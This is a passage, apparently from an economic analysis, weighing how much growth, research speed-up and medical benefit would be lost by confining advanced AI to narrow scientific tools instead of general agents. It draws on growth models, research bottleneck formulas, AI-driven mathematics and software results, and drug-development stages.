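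Whether growth explodes depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

If people improve by 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent and output grows by 3 percent, Φ is close to 1. Its exact value in the slow run is 0.95. In the fast run, where the automation rate is about 4 percent, Φ is about 2. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, if Φ is below 1. With n at 1 percent, growth in the slow run would eventually reach 19 percent a year, though this would take a very long time. If Φ were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the final rate would be 9 percent. Long-run growth is therefore sensitive to small differences in the automation rate, the number that came from ChatGPT.

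The answer also depends on the last few tasks to be automated. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. If such tasks account for 5 percent of the economy and machines can never do them, the static formula with σ = 0.3 implies that automation raises output to only 3.6 times its old level. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year by introspection.

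The 3.6 figure applies if everyone whose work the machines have taken over does no other work. If all those people and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks, and did them as well as the current workers, the formula for moving workers would give a rise of about 70 times. There would be twenty times as many carers as today. Few programmers would be as good at nursing as current nurses, but even a partial move would raise the ceiling a lot.

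Jones and Tonetti's runs suggest a rough ceiling on the income lost by banning general agents, although they do not simulate a ban. If confinement cancelled the whole acceleration and kept income on its old trend, income in the March version of the slow run would be 3 percent lower in 2040 and about 12 percent lower in 2060 than with the acceleration. In the fast run, it would be 58 percent lower in 2040 and 86 percent lower in 2050. Narrow tools would preserve some of the acceleration, so the losses would be smaller.

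If AI continues past trends, confining it to narrow tools sacrifices little for a generation and a great deal later. In the slow run, income looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or stop at 97 percent. If agents' only contribution were to automate the last 3 percent, banning them would sacrifice almost nothing this century. But agents would probably also speed up the automation of ordinary work long before then, and the loss could then grow quickly, as it does in the fast run.

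### The last human tasks

Economists who stress bottlenecks and people who expect explosive growth agree that growth would explode if machines could do everything, because machines would then build more machines and no human task would hold them back. Aghion and colleagues allowed for this possibility in 2017, though they warned that growth may be limited by what is essential but hard to improve. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek are among those who have since modelled the explosion in more detail. The two groups disagree about how soon, if ever, machines will take over the last human tasks.

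Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to decades of data from before modern AI, and that AI may change the numbers they treat as fixed. One is how quickly ideas get harder to find. In their model, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Coey thinks AI could lower that multiple by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If it fell to four, Φ in the slow run would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode.

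The explosion would still be about 120 years away if growth starts at 2 percent, by Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb of 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth) years. For the fast run, the same rule gave a much earlier date than the full simulation. This improvement would not require general agents, because a tool that searches and summarises the literature could supply much of it.

Coey's proposal to add "digital workers" to the model is more relevant to confinement. Digital workers would form a separate labour force that grows as fast as companies pay for more computing, so slow growth in the number of human workers would no longer hold back any task the digital ones could do. Under confinement, there would be few or no digital workers outside research. Coey has not built this model, and he concedes that only another model can displace the existing one.

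Firms also reorganise their work around whatever becomes cheap, so σ measured over a few years may be lower than σ over decades. Something similar happens in Jones and Tonetti's model, where capital replaces labour more easily than their σ of 0.3 implies once tasks can pass from people to machines. But reorganisation has been slow in the past. Jones notes that electricity and computers changed the economy over about 50 years. Agents might shorten that, since they could do much of the planning and programming involved.

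The sharpest disagreement is about robots. Peter McCluskey, of the blog Bayesian Investor, heard Jones speak in 2026 and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fast run. He predicts that around 2030 robots will do general physical work about as well as a typical person. Human labour would then no longer be the weak link, and he argues that σ between human tasks and the rest would stop mattering. Other limits, such as energy, would replace human labour as the constraint.

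McCluskey does not dispute the model's structure, and he thinks it would produce his growth rates if given his assumptions. He points out that its data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to capture much effect from AI whose learning carries over from one task to another. He also cites METR's measurements of the growing length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and claims that the trend extends to physical work. He has less evidence for that claim, which rests on two research projects on robot dexterity and his judgement that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

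If he is right about robots, the losses from confinement become large much sooner. A robot that can do whatever job its owner gives it is a general agent with a body, so the policy would forbid it, and people would have to go on doing the work that limits output. Aguirre's version of the policy would allow a machine that only lifts patients, because it is narrow. How much is lost then depends on whether engineers can cover the remaining physical work with many specialised machines, as they did in car factories. That seems feasible for lifting but much harder for looking after the dementia patient through a confused night, when nobody knows in advance what the patient will need.

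The economists' main reply is historical. Conversable Economist, drawing on Jones's journal article, reports that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Many of these inventions also made research more productive, yet the long-run growth rate did not rise. They may have kept it from falling, and AI could be the next such invention. The same article lists limits that robots would not remove, including land, natural resources and the pace of political and organisational change. The historical argument is weaker against full automation, however, because none of those inventions could do every task.

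Jones also points to cases where automation took longer than experts expected. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Today there are more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since the US defence agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. Both cases suggest that the last part of a job takes longest to automate. But Jones expects Uber drivers' wages to fall as the cars take over the whole task, so he does not think weak links last for ever.

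Forecasts for the next few years range from below what the slow run suggests to only moderately above it. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's reply that it could add 0.7. Over ten years, these gains would raise productivity by about 1 percent and 7 percent respectively. Both estimates predate agents that can work unaided for hours, and they would be poor guides if such agents spread quickly.

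Jones himself believes that AI will change the economy between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The dispute should be easier to judge in the early 2030s, when we can see what robots are able to do. McCluskey expects that by then machines will outperform people at any of Jones and Tonetti's example tasks that the economy needs for growth. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still be doing that work decades later.

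## How much can AI speed up research while people and laboratories remain essential?

People using narrow tools still have to choose problems, run experiments and decide what the results mean, so the benefit of the tools depends on how much faster research can go while people still do that work. Benjamin Jones (2025) offers a model for estimating this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He is an economist at Northwestern University who also wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, a different economist.

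### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones treats research as a set of tasks that a team must complete to improve some outcome, such as survival with a particular cancer. To design a cancer drug, researchers identify a mutation that drives the disease and work out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved. They then look for a compound that disrupts the protein without too many side effects, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold helps with the protein's structure, but much of the rest needs electron microscopes, mass spectrometers and people who know how to use them.

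In the model, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them for its cost, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the fast ones. How strongly they do so again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research tasks.

Benjamin Jones mostly uses σ = 0.5. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated σ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found values below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. Their estimates are based on how a team's output varies with its members, so they measure how much a weak colleague holds back a strong one. Applying them to AI assumes that a slow laboratory holds back a fast computer to the same degree.

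He also argues from experience that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he admits that progress in economics is hard to measure. The questions may also have got harder, in which case computers helped more than it appears.

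### Better machines at the same tasks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. Benjamin Jones shows that, for small improvements in machines, the return equals the share of research spending that goes to machines. Labour takes about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD figures, which leaves at most one third for machines. If machines become 1 percent better at the tasks they already do, research therefore speeds up by at most about a third of a percent.

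Improving machines brings diminishing returns. At σ = 0.5, his formula implies that doubling the productivity of machines makes research 1.23 times as fast. A tenfold improvement makes it 1.68 times as fast, a hundredfold improvement 2.04 times, and infinitely good machines 2.25 times. These figures are generous, because the non-labour third also pays for buildings, materials and telescopes. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite intelligence makes research 1.44 times as fast.

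### More tasks for the machines

AI can speed up research much more by taking over tasks that people do now. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that people do every task at first, and that a laboratory spreads its budget evenly over its tasks. At this value of σ, the speed of the research is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its tasks, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/speed. If every task has speed 1, the research also has speed 1.

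Now AI does half the tasks instantly and for free. For those tasks 1/speed is zero, so the average falls from 1 to 1/2 and research goes twice as fast. The laboratory then spends the half of its budget it has saved on the remaining tasks. This doubles their speed, so the average falls to 1/4 and research goes four times as fast as before AI.

For any share of tasks γ that AI does infinitely well, and any σ below 1, the result is

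speed-up = (1/(1 − γ))^(1/(1 − σ))

This is Benjamin Jones's model in the special case where machines do nothing at the start. It has the same form as the formula for an economy where all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Without the extra money for the remaining tasks, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ).

| Share of tasks AI performs (γ) | Speed-up at σ = 0.5 | Speed-up at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5, if freed money cannot help | At σ = 0.3, if freed money cannot help |
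|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 75% | 16 times | 7.2 times | 4 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 27 times | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 720 times | 100 times | 7.2 times |

Automating the last tasks matters most because the speed-up depends on how much work is left for people. Each time AI halves the remaining work, research speed increases by a factor of 4 at σ = 0.5, or 2.7 at σ = 0.3. Going from 98 to 99 percent automation therefore multiplies the speed by as much as going from zero to 50 percent. A laboratory that has automated nearly everything can spend its whole budget on the few tasks that still slow it down.

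Benjamin Jones's own figures are higher because he assumes that existing research machines also become infinitely good, which multiplies each result at σ = 0.5 by 2.25. If AI takes over 90 percent of researchers' present tasks, research becomes 225 times as fast. He calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, because growth became about 10 to 20 times as fast with the Industrial Revolution. However capable AI was, it would have to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks to reach that threshold. At σ = 0.3, it would have to take over 70 percent by the same formula. Amodei has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AIs working at 10 to 100 times human speed. By Benjamin Jones's estimate, they would miss the threshold if more than half of researchers' work had to happen away from a computer.

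AI also has to be cheap and reliable to take over a task. If a machine costs as much as the researcher and does the job no better, the laboratory gains nothing by using it. One error can also ruin a project, and a system that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time. People have to do any checking that can't be automated, and that work also limits the speed-up.

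### Time that money cannot shorten

The fixed-budget formula assumes that a laboratory can always speed up the remaining tasks by spending more on them, but often it can't. Spending more doesn't make cells divide faster, and a study of whether a treatment prevents relapse within five years takes at least five years.

A hypothetical laboratory spends twelve weeks on each experiment, with six weeks of planning and analysis while the incubators stand idle and six weeks of growing cells. Each stage takes half the budget. If AI did the planning and analysis instantly and for free, each experiment would take six weeks, and the laboratory could use the savings to double its number of incubators. It would then complete four times as many experiments a year, as the formula predicts.

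But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, extra incubators don't help. A series of ten experiments that used to take 120 weeks now takes 60, so the answer arrives only twice as fast. The table's columns without extra money are a better guide to such work. The same assumption explains why Benjamin Jones said in a San Francisco talk that perfecting half of all research tasks would double the rate of progress, while the model in his paper implies a factor of four. In the talk, he took the harmonic mean of one and infinity, which is two, without reallocating any money.

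### How long a speed-up lasts

A burst of faster research can also fade as the easier discoveries run out. Benjamin Jones cites evidence that this happens both in the economy as a whole and in the improvement of computer chips. Charles Jones and Tonetti assume that research becomes eight times as hard each time the stock of ideas doubles. On that assumption, a single, permanent fourfold increase in research productivity eventually leaves the stock of ideas 59 percent above its old path, because 1.59 × 1.59 × 1.59 is about 4. Growth then returns to its old rate. A hundredfold increase leaves the stock 4.6 times as large as it would have been. So at σ = 0.5, automating 90 percent of research instead of 50 percent makes research 25 times as fast at first, but the eventual stock of ideas only about 3 times as large.

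Benjamin Jones points out that even a modest acceleration would matter a great deal. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as people are today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. This rise in the growth rate is roughly the 1.44-fold speed-up from infinite intelligence in half the non-labour tasks. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, a single improvement could not sustain the faster growth for 150 years. AI would have to keep taking over tasks, or countries would have to spend ever more on research.

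He also describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields hold back the economy. Suppose that productivity grows by 1 percent a year everywhere until AI raises that growth to 10 percent in industries that make up half the economy. After 30 years, those industries are 17 times as productive and the others 1.35 times. If σ = 0.3 between the two groups and workers and capital stay where they are, total output is 1.8 times its old level, compared with 9 times under a simple average. If workers and capital moved freely to the slow industries, output would be 2.9 times its old level. Health works similarly, since a patient cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or develop dementia.

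### Mathematics

Mathematics has few physical bottlenecks, and AI has sped it up greatly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The annualized rate is 16 times the previous one-year record of four and at least 70 times the 1992 to 2025 average.

A 70-fold speed-up on a fixed budget would mean AI was doing about 88 percent of the work at σ = 0.5, or 95 percent at σ = 0.3. The true share could be lower, because AI companies have also put a lot of new money into these problems.

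The results are cheap, though. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to between $1,000 and $11,000 per result. A mathematician can easily spend months on such a problem, so the model is much cheaper. OpenAI describes 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Only 21 percent of the results are counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions.

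Counts of solved problems overstate the speed-up in mathematics as a whole. AI is working through questions that people collected over decades, and it will solve the easier ones first. The counts also include some older solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website of Paul Erdős's problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier and nobody had updated the list.

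People want more from mathematics than proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. One is a method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic operation in signal processing, that is very slightly faster in theory, but he does not expect anyone to use it soon. He has no doubt that some of the ideas will be useful once mathematicians understand them. Understanding 372 papers takes people a long time, so this becomes the new bottleneck unless they leave that to AI as well.

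### Research on computers

Software research also needs little equipment beyond computers, but its record is mixed. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note on METR's website, compares rates of discovery in several fields up to August 2026. The clearest acceleration is in finding security flaws. Developers of cURL, a program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June, about eight times the earlier rate. The rate rose about elevenfold for the encryption software OpenSSL and 2.5-fold for Microsoft's products.

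The number of discoveries can rise faster than their importance. Reported flaws rose by 45 percent in the first half of 2026, but flaws that attackers are known to exploit rose by only 10 percent. Attackers may need more time to exploit the new flaws, but the most serious categories of flaw have also grown less than the rest.

The same note finds no clear acceleration in improving algorithms. It tracks seven long-running measures, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of a commercial optimisation program and the time needed to train a small language model. Progress on these measures doesn't require a wet laboratory, so Benjamin Jones's model predicts that it would be fast if AI could do most of the tasks. Perhaps AI can't yet do them well enough, or people have spent less on improving these algorithms. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret.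 Whichever explanation is right, a field doesn't necessarily speed up just because it has no physical bottlenecks.

AI companies' own research provides a more detailed test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. Researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output went into high-level planning. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments.

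The agents have since improved quickly. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users.

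If agents did 46 percent of all research work infinitely well, the formula would give a speed-up of 3.4 times at σ = 0.5 and 2.4 times at σ = 0.3. The real speed-up is probably lower. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep many that they expect agents to fail. Agents also cost money. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. AI experiments can also occupy thousands of chips for weeks, much as a biology experiment occupies an incubator.

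### Experimental science

Laboratory sciences have no measure comparable to the count of solved mathematical problems. According to the note on METR's site, most scientists' work can't be scored with a single number. The problems that can be scored are mostly those with answers that are easy to check. Physical experiments are slow and expensive to check, so the fields most likely to have bottlenecks are also the hardest to measure.

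Suggesting new materials is only part of materials research. GNoME, a Google DeepMind program, predicts which combinations of elements form stable materials. Benjamin Jones says it proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew. Someone still has to make each promising material, measure its properties and find a use for it. If choosing candidates accounts for a quarter of the work, an AI that did it perfectly and for free would make materials research 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, or less if the money saved couldn't speed up the remaining steps.

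He gives the same assessment of AlphaFold. It solved a very hard problem and won its makers a Nobel Prize, but he does not expect it to make cancer drug discovery ten times as fast, because so many experimental steps follow, including clinical trials. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Alex Oettl (2026) contrasts drugs and computer chips with software. An AI can write, test and revise a program thousands of times entirely on a computer, but each round of testing a drug or chip requires a physical process.

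AI companies are more optimistic but offer little evidence. In a January report from OpenAI (2026), Kevin Weil, the head of its science programme, says researchers are using AI to "iterate faster in experimental work", but he does not say how much faster. OpenAI has also published case studies of scientists using GPT-5, and describes them as curated illustrations and "not a systematic sample". They show that AI can help with particular problems, but do not establish whether the speed-up is 10 percent or 300 percent.

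How much research progress society would lose by banning general agents depends on the field. Suppose that narrow tools can take over half the tasks in any field, and that agents can take over everything except the work that needs a laboratory or a person's judgement. At σ = 0.5, if that work makes up 40 percent of a laboratory science, research goes 4 times as fast with tools and 6.25 times as fast with agents. If it makes up 5 percent of mathematics, research goes 4 times as fast with tools and 400 times as fast with agents. Under a ban on agents, mathematics would therefore lose nearly all of its potential speed-up, while the laboratory science would keep most of its own. A specialised theorem prover could narrow the gap in mathematics by doing much more than half the work. The gap in the laboratory science would widen if agents could run robots that did the experiments. Agents that took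 over 90 percent of the tasks there would make research 100 times as fast by the formula, though only 10 times as fast if the remaining work was mostly waiting.

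## How much of AI's benefit would come through research?

How much faster research would raise living standards depends on how much research contributes to them. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that it contributes less than the AI industry thinks. They expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary jobs, such as selling goods, renting out houses and looking after office computers, rather than from research and development. If they are right, a law that confined AI to science would forbid its more valuable use.

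### The case for ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett start with labour productivity (output per hour worked), which grew by about 1.9 percent a year in the United States between 1988 and 2022. About half of that growth came from capital deepening, or more equipment per worker, and TFP growth contributed 0.8 percentage points.

Erdil and Barnett use a US Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 0.2 points for the contribution of privately funded R&D to labour productivity growth. They add about 0.2 points for public research, based on Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), which credited it with a quarter of TFP growth. By this estimate, R&D contributed about 0.4 points in total, or some 20 percent of that growth. They attribute much of the remaining TFP growth to better management, learning by doing and the spread of know-how between firms.

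Erdil and Barnett then compare how strongly output responds to labour and to R&D. When labour increases by 1 percent, US output rises by about 0.6 percent. They put the response to R&D at about a fifth of that, or 0.12 percent. If these responses held for large changes, ten times as much labour would make output 4 times as large, while ten times as much R&D would raise it by only about a third. The larger economy could also reinvest its output in more capital and gain more from learning by doing, and they think growth might eventually be ten times as fast as today.

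Investment seems to fit their account. Capital deepening contributed about five times as much to growth as private R&D did, and they report that the country spends $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D. But $1 trillion is roughly what the country spends on all R&D, including the quarter that is public. Without that quarter, capital spending is nearer seven times private R&D spending, which still fits loosely.

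Erdil and Barnett concede that a technology that fully automated R&D and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Three extra points a year for 20 years would make people about 80 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, so research could be worth a great deal even if it supplied only a minority of AI's benefit. But this estimate applies only to full automation, which they think would require abilities broad enough to automate most other jobs first.

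They also doubt that AI research will be an exception, where AI improves its own software in an accelerating loop. Such research needs both ideas and computing power for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were 0.7, the loop would die out before software became ten times as efficient. Supporters of confinement want to prevent this loop, so any benefits it might bring count as lost.

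### The case for science

The heads of the leading AI companies talk mostly about science. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis hoped for cures for perhaps all diseases and new sources of energy. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *Three Observations* that AI's effect on scientific progress "may surpass everything else". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is more confident that AI can invent fundamental technologies than that it can raise economic growth, because people constrain the economy in many ways.

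None of the three estimates how the benefit would divide between research and ordinary work. They also have general systems in mind. Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them, through robots or by instructing people, and he stresses that he does not mean a tool for analysing data. Someone could agree with him that science matters most and still think narrow tools would deliver little of its benefit.

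### What the 20 percent leaves out

The 0.2 points for private R&D cover only spillovers, the gains to firms that use knowledge someone else paid for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* explains that the total effect also includes the return to the firm that did the research, which the national accounts treat as income from capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts this direct return at 0.1 points a year since 1987. Adding it raises the contribution of all R&D from 0.4 to 0.5 points, a quarter of labour productivity growth.

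The size of the spillovers is partly an assumption. According to its *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012), the Bureau of Labor Statistics multiplies the yearly increase in the stock of private R&D by a return of 30 percent, which it chose after reviewing many studies. If the true return were twice as high, the contribution would be too. The Bureau chose 10 percent for public research, where the evidence was thinner. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140 to 210 percent on the government's non-defence research, even though they have lowered their estimate of public research's share of TFP growth from a quarter to a fifth. The methods differ, but estimates this far apart cannot support a precise figure for R&D as a whole.

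Capital deepening causes a bigger problem. When research makes a machine better or cheaper and firms buy more of it, growth accounting attributes the gain to the purchase rather than the research, as the technical note acknowledges. Capital deepening has added about 0.9 points a year to US labour productivity since 1987. Computers and other information equipment account for 0.3 of those points, and software, along with a little film and music, for another 0.2. The stock of computers grew by 14 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent for buildings, largely because engineers kept making computers faster and cheaper. If we attributed the contribution of all this equipment and software to research, research's share would rise to about half.

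That is too generous, because people also had to build the chip factories and learn to run them. A more systematic correction accounts for the way higher TFP makes investment more profitable. Suppose TFP rises by 1 percent and capital earns a third of income. Output rises by 1 percent at once. Firms then add capital until it has grown in proportion to output, which brings the total rise in output to 1.5 percent. Crediting research with that investment too raises its contribution from 0.4 to 0.6 points, or about 30 percent of the growth in labour productivity.

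Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, treat investment this way and reach a much higher figure for 1950 to 2007. They attribute 58 percent of the growth in output per hour to a rising share of workers doing research in the advanced countries, and another 21 percent to population growth, which also increased the number of researchers. Their result is high because they assume that all TFP growth comes from researchers' ideas.

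| How the credit is divided | Research's share of US labour productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett's accounting | 20% |
| The same, plus direct returns to the firms that did the research | 25% |
| Erdil and Barnett's accounting, plus investment that followed from higher TFP | 30% |
| Direct returns included, plus all information equipment and software | 50% |
| Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | 58%, or 79% with population growth |

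Erdil and Barnett accept that the data may understate spillovers, but argue that research is unlikely to explain most of TFP because TFP differs between places and periods for many other reasons. Two countries can have access to the same journals and machines, yet one can be far more productive. Using an influential study of how ideas get harder to find, they calculate that even if research explained all TFP growth, a 1 percent increase in R&D spending would raise output by about 0.3 percent, half the effect of a 1 percent increase in labour.

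They also agree that technical progress is essential, but distinguish it from explicit R&D. New technology needs infrastructure and a great deal of labour outside the laboratory to make experiments possible and put the results into use. They expect AI to speed up science mainly by doing this surrounding work, even after it takes over R&D.

An engineer argues nearly the opposite in *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*. Advanced equipment is expensive largely because making it takes skilled work, so better technology could make capital accumulate much faster. A medical MRI scanner often costs more than $1 million, in large part because its magnet requires specialised machinery that manufacturers build in small numbers. The engineer got this cost breakdown from an AI model and does not trust its exact figures. If skilled labour were free, the capital stock might grow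 faster than South Korea's peak rate of about 13 percent a year.

This is a good reason not to treat capital deepening as a rival to technology, but it only partly supports confinement. A narrow tool could design a cheaper magnet, but making skilled labour free throughout the supply chain would take general agents, because that labour includes purchasing, production planning and much routine engineering.

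### When research becomes abundant

Research's past contribution to growth depends on how fast research effort grew and how much each increase added. In Fernald and Jones's figures, the number of researchers grew by 4.2 percent a year and each 1 percent increase added 0.38 percent to the stock of ideas, which gives growth of 1.6 percent a year. AI could make research effort grow much faster than the supply of trained scientists ever did. To add three percentage points to yearly growth, effort would have to grow by an extra 8 percent a year if each 1 percent increase still added 0.38 percent, 10 percent if it added 0.3 percent, or 25 percent if it added 0.12 percent, which is Erdil and Barnett's figure. Effort includes laboratories, so more software alone would not be enough. The amount that each increase adds could also change, since Fernald and Jones warn that ideas may become easier to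 find, or run out.

Erdil and Barnett's figures also imply that the first AI workers would do more good in research than in ordinary work. Labour as a whole has about five times the effect of R&D on output, but the country spends about 20 times as much on it. An extra dollar spent on research therefore raises output roughly four times as much as one spent on ordinary labour, although the gain takes longer to arrive. So while computing power is scarce, reserving it for science might reduce AI's benefit only slightly, or even increase it.

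Without restrictions, AI companies would probably focus on ordinary tasks rather than research. Erdil and Barnett expect this partly because most of the benefit of research goes to people who never pay the company that did it. Their forecast is based on what would be profitable, so it may not hold under confinement, which would change what the companies could sell.

Once AI labour is plentiful, the total effect matters more than the return on each dollar. Suppose narrow tools quadruple research effort, while general agents quadruple both research effort and all other labour. If the elasticity of output is 0.3 with respect to R&D and 0.6 with respect to other labour, output eventually rises by 52 percent with tools and 248 percent with agents. Tools then deliver 21 percent of the gain from agents. That share falls to 11 percent if the R&D elasticity is 0.12 and rises to 24 percent if it is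 0.38.

These shares assume that the responses stay constant, which ignores weak links. If automating ordinary office work raised output by only 19 percent, as in Jones and Tonetti's example at σ = 0.3, the tools' share would rise from 21 to 64 percent. Research keeps more of its value then because a better idea can raise productivity in the bottleneck itself. Critics are right that past shares will not hold, but the shares could rise or fall.

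### Market value and welfare value

The market value of research is what its buyers pay for it. Its effect on GDP is larger because it includes spillovers. Its welfare value is larger still because it also includes benefits beyond the price people pay, such as extra years of life.

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) estimates the effect on GDP by considering a country that stops all innovation for one year and then resumes where it left off. The country saves a year's R&D spending, about 2.7 percent of GDP, but it reaches every later level of income a year late, which makes it about 1.8 percent poorer in each future year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent loss is equivalent to losing 1.8 ÷ 0.05, or 36 percent, of a year's GDP today. Each dollar of R&D therefore brings about $13 of benefit.

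This baseline assumes that R&D produces all growth in income per person. Jones and Summers also test less favourable assumptions, including slow diffusion and learning by doing, and ITIF (2020) gives their range as $4 to $20 per dollar. If research adds only 0.4 points of growth, Erdil and Barnett's figure, the same formula gives a return of about $3 per dollar, still much more than the research costs.

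All these figures are averages, and additional research may return less. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, built a model based on Jones and Summers's method and concluded that some efforts to speed up innovation were probably worth funding, but remained sceptical that faster innovation should be society's first priority.

GDP captures little of the value of better health, which is one of the main aims of R&D. A drug that gives 100,000 patients one more healthy year each, at $10,000 per patient, would have sales of $1 billion. If each patient values the year at $100,000, the benefit is $10 billion. When the patent expires and the price falls to $100, the next 100,000 patients gain just as much health, but sales are only $10 million. A measure based on sales would therefore count their benefit as a hundredth as large.

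Erdil and Barnett's accounting leaves this value out, so it probably understates the share of AI's benefit that would come through research. The size of the difference depends on the size of the health gains. In the example where tools deliver 21 percent of the agents' gain in output, suppose that research produces health gains worth as much as its gains in output, and that these health gains are the same with tools and agents. Tools would then deliver 34 percent of the agents' total gain. Counting the extra leisure from ordinary automation, which GDP also misses, would lower that share.

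### What confinement would keep

Confining advanced AI to narrow scientific tools preserves the discoveries that people can make with those tools, and the spillovers and investment that follow. If a tool finds a better battery material, any manufacturer can still build factories to produce it, and drivers benefit even if no office uses AI agents. Patients also still get the health gains from any cures that narrow tools can produce.

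Confining AI to narrow scientific tools gives up the labour of AI agents and the gains that would have followed from it, including cheaper services, more output to reinvest and the learning that comes from producing on a larger scale. It also loses some of the benefit of research, because people would have to plan the new laboratories, order the equipment and organise the production of whatever is discovered with the tools. Many of the lost gains would also have come soonest. For example, an agent can take over a firm's accounts within weeks, while a new battery material may take a decade to be used in cars.

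## Could narrow tools deliver the medical gains on their own?

Medicine is the strongest case for narrow tools. Finding a drug depends largely on prediction, which narrow AI does well, and a cure can be worth far more to patients than its price. But most of a drug's development is testing on people, which takes years however good the software is.

### From target to patient

A drug's target is the molecule it acts on, usually a protein. Once a compound has passed tests in cells and animals, developers use a Phase 1 trial in about 50 people to find a safe dose. A Phase 2 trial in a couple of hundred patients tests whether the drug seems to work, and a Phase 3 trial in about 600 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve it.

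Most of the figures below come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), which uses data from 2000 to 2018. Costs are in 2018 dollars, and each stage is timed from its start to the start of the next. The figures leave out early discovery, which usually takes three to five years according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

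| Stage | Time | Cost per candidate | Candidates that go on | What a narrow tool can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3–5 years | Not included | Not included | Suggest the target and design the compound |
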